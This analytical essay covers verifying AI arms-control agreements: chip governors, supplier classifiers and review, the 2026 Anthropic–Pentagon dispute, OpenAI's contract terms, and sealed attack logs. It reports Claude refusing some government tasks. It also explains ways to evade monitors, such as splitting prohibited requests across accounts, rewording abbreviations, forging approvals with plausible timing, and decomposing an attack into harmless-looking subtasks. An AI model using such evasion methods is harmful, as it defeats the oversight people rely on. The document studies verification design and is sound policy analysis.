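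Rival states would have to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that its case could hold two processors, one designed by each side, and that the device would lock if their results differed. They also suggest that inspectors test perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 had been sabotaged, but a 0.8 per cent chance if only eight had been, which is enough for one server.

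Installing flexHEGs everywhere would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. But Aarne and Petrie argue that verifying civilian computing may often be unnecessary, because states may trust their intelligence services to find all the relevant military sites. B would then need flexHEGs only on A's 2,000 military chips. Replacing those chips at the same price would cost $60 million.

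This argument is convincing for a weapon or laboratory that has to be in a particular place, but much weaker for general-purpose models. The military site that B's satellites find may contain only screens and keyboards, while the model runs in a commercial data centre 500 kilometres away. Aarne and Petrie accept that some dangerous military uses may not be tied to easily detected facilities.

A and B may be able to avoid this problem for the promise they made. The model can't start an attack without reaching a weapon, wherever it runs, so B could require a gate on every launcher's firing computer and ignore the 100,000 civilian chips. This seems feasible for large missiles, which states have counted for decades. It would be far harder for small drones, which soldiers can assemble and modify in a workshop. A flexHEG in a civilian drone wouldn't solve this either, since a chip can hardly detect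 that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs. A gate on the launcher also wouldn't help verify a limit on planning or ranking targets.

### Military objections

A general could reasonably object to letting a device that a rival helped design monitor everything the chip does on a classified network. Aarne and Petrie reply that the site could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short statements of compliance. A could read each statement before passing it on, so the device could secretly send out very little. This is a good answer to concerns about the content of requests, but B would still learn from the statements how many devices were working, and perhaps where.

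A bigger fear with the stricter form of the device is that B could switch off A's computers in a war. Ansari considers the objection to remote shutdown political rather than technical, and expects many states to find such power over their chips unacceptable. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which chips need regular permission to keep running, but A's own machines grant it. B could see how many chips were active but could not stop them.

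If B can't stop anything, A can end the verification whenever it likes. Aarne and Petrie concede this, but think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces, and the United States soon withheld its own. The United States could at least see that Russia had stopped. B would also have a warning if a gate stopped reporting, although it might come only minutes before an attack.

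Reliability is a separate worry, because a device that locks when two processors disagree will also lock when one is faulty, and soldiers under fire will not wait for an engineer to fix it. A could demand an emergency override, but B would then have to trust A not to use it. One compromise is an override that breaks a visible seal, so A can fire in an emergency but can't hide afterwards that it bypassed the gate.

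The hardware isn't ready either. Ansari rates flexHEGs as needing more research, and cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A small military fleet could probably have them sooner.

Aarne and Petrie leave open how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war begins. Seals and visits can reveal a swap in peacetime, but inspectors will not be there once fighting starts. The restricted chip could still be worth having even if it stays in place only until then, because its main benefit would be in a crisis, when neither government wants a war and a model that fires by mistake could start one.

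## Monitoring what the model is used for

Attestation can confirm that a server runs the declared model, but not what officers ask the model to do. Somebody has to examine the requests and answers to find that out. AI companies already do this for their civilian customers, mostly to catch fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make weapons. Recognising a military purpose is harder, and the Pentagon's disputes with its suppliers in 2026 suggest that armed forces will resist outside monitoring.

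### How suppliers watch their customers

Suppliers start by checking who holds the account. They know its e-mail address, its payment details and roughly where its owner logs in, and they can ask for more. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some businesses to show a government identity document before they can build software on its most advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by entities based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. These checks work fairly well against petty criminals but poorly against states, because states can issue genuine passports and register real companies.

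A classifier, usually a smaller model, reads a request, an answer or a whole conversation and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. If that likelihood is above a threshold the supplier sets, the software can block the answer, or let it through and queue the conversation for review. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent customers.

In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of this method under the name Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers wrote down which requests about subjects such as chemical weapons were acceptable, had a model generate examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests, and trained classifiers on them. They then tried 10,000 prompts designed to trick Claude into giving forbidden answers. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing by 23.7 per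 cent and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

Staff review some of the conversations that classifiers flag. They can look through the account's history, search for other accounts with the same payment card, and close them all. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The hackers had told Claude they were testing a client's defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September and needed about ten days to work out the extent of the operation.

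Suppliers also want to discover uses that nobody has written a classifier for, without staff reading private conversations. Anthropic built Clio to do this and described it in December 2024. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude gives each group a title, and Clio discards any group that is too small. Staff see only the titles and sizes of the remaining groups. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

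Summaries like these might appeal to a state worried about its secrets. B could learn that A's forces had made 40,000 requests about vehicle repairs last month without learning which vehicles had broken down. But Clio discards rare uses to protect individuals, so it would also discard a few dozen requests that started attacks.

### When the text does not show the purpose

A classifier for chemical weapons can look for the names of nerve agents. Many military requests contain nothing comparable:

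| Request | Possible civilian user | Possible military user | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a voice message: "Bring the three trucks to the bridge before six" | A builder with foreign subcontractors | An analyst with an intercepted call | Who recorded the message, and how |
| Plan a night route for 12 heavy lorries that avoids the motorway | A company that delivers wind turbines | An officer with an ammunition convoy | What the lorries carry |
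| Count and describe the vehicles in an aerial photograph | A town planner | A targeting cell | Who took the photograph, and which program receives the answer |

The request contains none of the facts in the last column. If one route-planning request in 10,000 comes from an army, and soldiers and trucking companies word such requests the same way, even the best possible monitor, reading only the text, would put the chance of a military purpose at one in 10,000.

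Context can help reviewers identify military use. Suppose the user attaches a document with an abbreviation that is 1,000 times as common in military requests as in civilian ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a military purpose rises to about 9 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. An army could avoid even this by using a simple program to replace its abbreviations with ordinary words before sending the request. Reviewers can probably learn more from the account's earlier requests, the tools connected to it and the hours at which it is active, which are harder to disguise than wording.

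Monitors on a classified military network can assume that every request is military, but they still have to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. Under A and B's agreement, the two can be identical. For example, an officer might ask the model to rank 40 buildings by their importance to the enemy's supply lines. The agreement permits this if an officer then approves each attack, but not if the list goes straight to a launcher. The violation happens after the request, in a different program, so even a perfect classifier could not detect it from the request.

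### One billion requests

Rare violations cause a further problem, even when the text does contain good clues. Take a hypothetical supplier that handles one billion requests, of which 100,000 break the rules. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 999,900 | 1,094,900 |
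| Not flagged | 5,000 | 998,900,100 | 998,905,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only 95,000 of the 1,094,900 alarms are right, or 8.7 per cent. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of requests that break the rules, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. Because *p* is so small here, the result depends mostly on *f*. To make half of the alarms right, the supplier would have to cut *f* from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

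Staff would need about 36,500 hours to review all the alarms at two minutes each. If the billion requests in the example were one day's traffic, the supplier would need about 4,600 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. An *f* of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic, because Anthropic's classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests on subjects that are much easier to recognise than military purpose. At that rate, only 2.4 per cent of the alarms in the example would be correct.

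Suppliers can identify prohibited use much more reliably by counting alarms for each account. An innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests will set off one false alarm on average, while an account that sends 1,000 prohibited requests will set off about 950 alarms. This works if the mistakes are random, but a haulage company whose requests all resemble military logistics would repeatedly set off false alarms. A state could also spread its prohibited requests over thousands of accounts to keep the count on each one low.

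Monitoring a military network directly would also make a larger share of alarms correct, because violations would be a larger share of the traffic. If 1 per cent of ten million military requests were prohibited, the same classifier would produce 95,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably rise, though, since permitted military requests resemble prohibited ones much more than homework does. If that rate reached 5 per cent, the share of correct alarms would fall back to 16 per cent. In each of these examples, the classifier misses 5,000 prohibited requests.

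### Anthropic's two prohibitions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a limit on use that the supplier could not monitor at all. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

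Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each request a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests. Anthropic also can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual, so Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

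Anthropic has made one publicly known attempt to learn about a particular use of Claude. After an American military operation abroad, one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. But Under Secretary Emil Michael later cited the question as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. A treaty inspector could expect a similar reaction, at least from a government that regards questions as accusations.

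### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. Officials asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

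Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael e-mailed Amodei a new draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

The government's practical argument is that a supplier with its own limits might fail the armed forces at a critical moment. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the court's opinion that Claude had refused some tasks that government users wanted. Lin describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable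 Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found no evidence that this was technically possible, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The argument is stronger for future versions, because Anthropic trains each one and an armed force can't keep the same model for ever while its rivals upgrade. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude before they approve it, but a test may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Judge Neomi Rao made a similar point at the appeal hearing when she called the model "a fundamental black box", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, the same problem would exist with a supplier that signed every clause the Pentagon wanted.

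Hegseth also accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, which he believes belong to the president and elected officials. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, likewise objects to suppliers who reserve control over lawful military uses. Michael also said Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its prohibitions if the Pentagon phoned to ask. A commander would understandably dislike having to do that during an attack. Even a critic of the designation, writing for Lawfare, accepted that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

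Anthropic's reasons for the limits were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail. On surveillance, the company argued that the people who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. It also said that the limits were central to why it exists. It accepted that the armed forces make military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that withdraws can avoid taking part in uses it objects to, but the customer can still pursue those uses with another company's model.

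### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for the company on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that a company that openly insists on its contract terms does not fit that definition. The Pentagon remained free to buy a different model.

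On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something. Anthropic's intent didn't matter, because the definition, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

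Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion rather than "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract, because the words around it in the law include "sabotage". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department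 of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. By then the practical outcome was largely settled, because the Pentagon was already planning in September to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported.

Neither court had to decide whether anyone could check compliance with the two prohibitions. But the dispute is discouraging for any treaty that would rely on suppliers to report forbidden uses. B would be depending on an AI company that A can regulate, prosecute and stop paying. Under the September ruling, even a supplier that only enforces its published terms can lose its government business.

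### OpenAI's cloud and safety software

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and tried to add the technical checks that Anthropic's contract lacked. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software around them, including classifiers it can update, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances on the project. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

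OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. According to Lin's order, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was writing about a competitor on the day it won a contract and the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. His opinion therefore needs some independent support, and OpenAI's published terms provide a fair amount.

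The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban such weapons. If officials decided a weapon needed no operator, the clause on human control would not obviously stop them from using OpenAI's model in it. OpenAI says the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the directive, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy in general.

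The cloud-only rule is easier to check, because OpenAI would know if it had handed over the weights. But the rule does not rule out autonomous weapons as firmly as OpenAI suggests, because a drone can reach a cloud model by radio, and an officer can load a target list from the cloud onto a drone that has no radio.

Like other classifiers, these may detect an open request to control a swarm of drones, but not whether an officer approved the target list they processed a minute ago. OpenAI also does not explain in its announcement who keeps the logs, or how much its cleared staff may read. These employees depend on the government for their clearances and could not publicly describe a violation if they found one. Outsiders would have to take OpenAI's word that the Pentagon was complying, just as they had to take the Pentagon's word under the Anthropic contract.

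| | What the supplier could see | What the Pentagon could see | What the supplier could do about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Classifier alerts, and some conversations that staff review | Only its own use | Block the request or close the account |
| Claude Gov | No requests and no risk scores | Its own requests and answers, and presumably the scores | Complain, or refuse to supply the next model |
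| OpenAI's classified cloud | The results of its own classifiers, and an unpublished amount of the traffic | Its own requests and answers | Block the request or end the contract |

OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier much more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI can update its classifiers at will. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a model that stops working in battle, those classifiers should have troubled it more than two clauses in a contract. Some false alarms are inevitable, so the classifiers could block a lawful order even though OpenAI agreed to all lawful purposes.

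One addition to the OpenAI contract is easier to monitor than the rest. On 2 March OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This restricts who uses the model, not what they use it for, so a supplier can check compliance against a list of accounts without having to judge why someone wants a translation. The check fails if an analyst borrows a colleague's login.

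### Sealed records

All these arrangements require somebody to watch the traffic continuously. The alternative is to record it and look only when there is a reason to. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this for autonomous weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. An armed force would record each attack and fix the record cryptographically at the time, so that any later alteration would leave evidence. It would open the record only for an inquiry. If the Pentagon had kept records like these, Anthropic could have asked a cleared arbitrator to look up what Claude did in the Maduro operation instead of asking Palantir.

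For A and B's agreement, the system could work like this:

1. The gate, which blocks unapproved firing orders, shows an officer the target and the proposed weapon. The officer approves with a personal key card.
2. The gate saves the contents of the screen, the officer's signature and the time in an encrypted record, and adds a long random number.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the record and sends only the fingerprint to an office in a neutral country. The office adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a receipt.
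4. The gate releases the weapon once the receipt arrives.
5. If B later questions the attack, A opens the record for an agreed panel, which recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the receipt.

The random number prevents B from guessing what a record contains. If a record held only coordinates, B could compute the fingerprint of every possible target and look for a match. An area 1,000 kilometres on each side contains ten billion 10-metre squares, and a good graphics chip can fingerprint them all within seconds.

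The receipt proves that the record existed before the weapon fired, so A can't cover up an unapproved attack by writing an approval afterwards. A would have to forge the approval before the attack, without knowing which attacks anyone would ask about. It could do this by giving a program the officer's card and letting it approve everything. The panel might then notice that the officer had apparently approved 40 targets in a minute, or had approved some while on leave. A more careful forgery, with plausible pauses between approvals and times that matched the real duty roster, could well go undetected.

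A could also leave attacks out of the log. Attested logging software would make this difficult on the declared server, but not on a launcher with no gate. B can check for omissions by comparing the receipts with attacks it knows about from its own sources. If A left out 10 per cent of its attacks and B asked about 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If A left out only 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent. B would normally have good information about attacks on its own territory, but once a war has started, neither side may care much about the agreement. The method is better suited to a single unexplained strike in a tense peace, when B badly needs to know whether someone ordered it.

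Waiting for a receipt takes a fraction of a second on a good connection. Under enemy jamming, the receipt might never arrive, so A would want permission to fire first and send the fingerprint later. B would then have no proof that approval came before those attacks. A might also object that the neutral office could infer from each fingerprint that an attack is about to happen. A could hide the real fingerprints among meaningless ones sent at regular intervals, but it would have to account for the meaningless ones later, because otherwise it could use them for forged approvals.

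With all of this in place, sealed records could verify human approval in a limited sense. For any attack that B knows about, A could prove that someone with an authorised card approved that target and that weapon before the launch. The record would also include what was on the screen, so the panel could judge whether the officer had enough information to make a decision, but not whether the officer read it.

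A can refuse to open a record or claim to have lost it. B would still know the record existed, because it would have the receipt. But A might have an honest reason to refuse, such as that the screen showed an image from a satellite whose capabilities A keeps secret.

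## What inspection reveals and how much doubt is acceptable

A government that refuses to show inspectors a satellite image may be keeping the agreement and withholding the image for security reasons. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this conflict between openness and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Fear of cheating alone does not seem to explain why they rarely do, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

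### The trade-off between transparency and security

With A as the inspected state and B as the inspecting one, the argument runs:

1. Both states would gain from an agreement, because it would save them the cost of an arms race or a war.
2. A will keep the agreement only if B is likely enough to catch it cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
3. If B's satellites and spies aren't good enough, A has to open some of its facilities.
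4. Those facilities also contain other secrets, such as weak points in A's defences.
5. B can't bind itself not to exploit what it learns. A will therefore refuse any access that would make attacking, or building up forces, more attractive to B than keeping the agreement. This is the security requirement.
6. If the least access that B needs exceeds the most that A can safely give, the two states can't agree, even though both would be better off if they did.

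Coe and Vaynman turn the transparency requirement into an inequality. Leaving out their discount for future gains, it is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

A secret effort to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in a given period. If it succeeds, A gains *G* compared with being caught and punished. B detects the effort with probability *τ*. The agreement saves *S*, which is therefore the most B can offer A for complying.

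If *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 30 and *S* is 5, B needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detection. If *G* rises to 45, B needs at least 67 per cent. If A can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance, the agreement works when *G* is 30 but fails when it is 45.

The inequality fits software less well than missiles. Coe and Vaynman assume everyone notices a successful effort at once, but a cable from A's model to a launcher could stay secret until A used it. They also assume B never gets a false alarm. Both assumptions make verification look easier than it would be for A and B.

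Their historical evidence is strongest for Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission.

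Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused that spending. Governments had other reasons to arm, and an official who dislikes an agreement can always cite the risk of espionage.

### Secrets in a shared data centre

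The damage from an inspection depends on which secrets Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" with the thing inspected. If civilian and military users share a model, they may also share a building. It could hold a company's weights, its customers' private conversations and an army's requests, and each check on A would expose something different:

| Check | What B needs to know | What else B could learn |
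|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the military chips | Whether more than 2,000 are running | When A's staff are unusually busy |
| Sample of requests to the civilian chips | Whether any of them starts an attack | Citizens' medical questions, companies' unreleased software |
| Inspection of a launcher | Whether a cable bypasses the gate | Where the launcher is and how to disable it |
| Sealed record of an attack | Whether an officer approved it | What A's satellites can see |

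If one request in 10,000 is military, B would have to read about a million requests to see 100 military ones. Nearly all the people whose privacy it invaded would have nothing to do with the agreement.

Moving the military work to its own building would protect the civilians and make the two uses easier to distinguish. But everything in that building would be a military secret, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to resist inspections most at sites their armed forces own. Separation would therefore reduce how much access B needs but make each visit more dangerous for A. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

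### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better inspection instruments can make agreement harder, because software that finds violations in a stream of data can also find secrets in it. Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. Even brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected state also has to worry about what better software will extract from the same data in ten years.

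Daley describes a loop:

1. A fears what B could infer, so it releases less data.
2. B becomes less certain that A is complying.
3. B improves its analysis, which helps it detect violations but also helps it infer A's secrets.
4. Opponents of the agreement in B's capital point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. B asks for more access, which makes A more afraid.

Suppose B needs an 80 per cent chance of detection. A is willing to release weekly figures on chip use, which give B a 60 per cent chance. B then buys software that would raise this to 75 per cent using the same figures. A learns of the software, decides that weekly figures now reveal too much, and offers only monthly ones. Even with the new software, these give B a 45 per cent chance, which is lower than before it bought the software.

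This mechanism is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which it has happened, and the Cold War is a counterexample. According to Coe and Vaynman, the first strategic arms limits became possible when the superpowers grew more confident that they could monitor each other without inspections. Satellites made agreement easier because they would have photographed the silos anyway, so signing exposed very little more. Daley's loop applies to data that A would release only under the agreement, such as its logs and meter readings.

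### Releasing only the answer

Daley's remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the fact B needs from everything else, and A should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. This is stricter than having inspectors promise to ignore whatever else they see. Managed access at chemical plants relies partly on covers and locked doors, but A would want proof that a sensor had not saved a copy of the other information.

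Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This is useful evidence, but Daley cautions that it does not show that a whole inspection system could filter out leaks when a hostile state is trying to exploit it.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a design that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Devices on the network record what the chips did. The inspected party keeps these records, and the inspecting party receives only signed fingerprints of them. Later the inspecting party picks some records at random, and the inspected party feeds them into a secure computer. The computer checks them against the fingerprints and gives an answer in a format that both sides chose beforehand. The inspecting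 party has to trust this computer to answer correctly, and the inspected party has to trust it to reveal nothing else.

If each answer is only "pass" or "fail", 10,000 answers contain at most 10,000 bits of information, about as much as 200 words of plain text. But if B could choose its own yes-or-no questions, 20 would be enough to pick out one square among a million on a map, and so perhaps to locate a mobile launcher. The two states would have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the answer format, and limit how often B could ask.

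Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, because a detailed radiation reading can confirm that a warhead is real but may also reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive reading and displays only the result. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that avoids collecting the full reading. The inspector gets counts of neutrons at selected energies, "never a spectrum", and uses them to accept or reject the warhead.

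Crude sensors can have the same advantage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that power readings give a noisy, coarse picture of a data centre, which may help when leaks are states' main worry.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools can make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That hope is reasonable for a rule that a computer can check, such as "every firing order carries an officer's signature". It is less reasonable for a rule about purpose. Inspectors can compare a warhead with a known warhead, but they have no similar reference for judging whether a request to rank 40 buildings is legitimate. They would have to examine the circumstances of the request, which A wants to hide.

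Some proposals rule out filtering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its technical body pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China so that each can judge compliance for itself. This would protect both countries from a biased or incompetent inspectorate. If the data were military, though, each government would gain access that Coe and Vaynman expect the other to refuse.

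### Three inspections or seven

No filter will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they eventually agreed on left out underground tests, which were the ones that required visits.

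Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose the instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would have had a 3 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If ten tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 27 and 53 per cent. Good intelligence about where to look would have raised all these figures. Seven visits were better than three, but no calculation could show that seven were adequate and three were not.

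The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has written a history of such disputes. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable opinions, and politicians choose within that range. One dispute concerned explosions in large underground caverns, which muffle the shock. How much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could easily hide an explosion this way. Supporters stressed the difficulty of doing so and the consequences of being caught.

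A simple calculation shows how people can agree about an instrument and disagree about a treaty. Suppose that B has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, that an undetected one would cost it 100, and that the agreement is otherwise worth 5. An official who puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent expects a loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, and accepts. A colleague who puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 8, and refuses. (Better detection would also deter some cheating, so the two numbers aren't independent.)

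Coe and Vaynman think that accounts like Gallagher's put too much weight on domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe, so the other side won't allow inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. The 1963 talks fit both accounts. If Moscow had not feared spies, it would have given up very little by accepting four more visits. But the trade-off can't explain why Washington settled on seven visits rather than five.

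Some opponents may not want an agreement on any terms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and better sensors are unlikely to change their minds. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compares how intensively different treaties verify compliance, which is a good way to see how unusual a proposal is. But counting inspections doesn't help much in judging whether verification is adequate, because even an intensive system can be inadequate if the violation is small enough.

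Daley suggests that the two sides test proposed methods together before their positions harden. They would agree in advance on what a cheat could do, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the margins of error, while a panel with security clearances kept the methods of evasion secret. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants shorter rounds of testing because AI would change several times over in two decades. The tests would make it harder for anyone to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement was close, though B would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

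For A and B, a standard of adequacy would have to specify how large a violation B must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon. Engineers can test a standard such as "a 90 per cent chance of finding ten altered launchers within six months", but not one that requires only "effective verification".

### Whether weak checks add up

B might reach its standard by combining several mediocre checks. Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Three observe machines through security features in the chips, devices on the network, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to support all four claims about large-scale computing that inspectors must confirm.

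If six checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88 per cent.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check gives a false alarm about an honest state in 5 per cent of years, B will have at least one false alarm in about 26 per cent of years. B could require two checks to flag a violation before it accuses anyone, but it would then miss more real violations.

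The 88 per cent figure holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that whatever defeats one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. A power meter and a microphone beside the same rack may not be independent, because a corrupt reference recording like the one that defeated Kimpson's monitor could defeat both.

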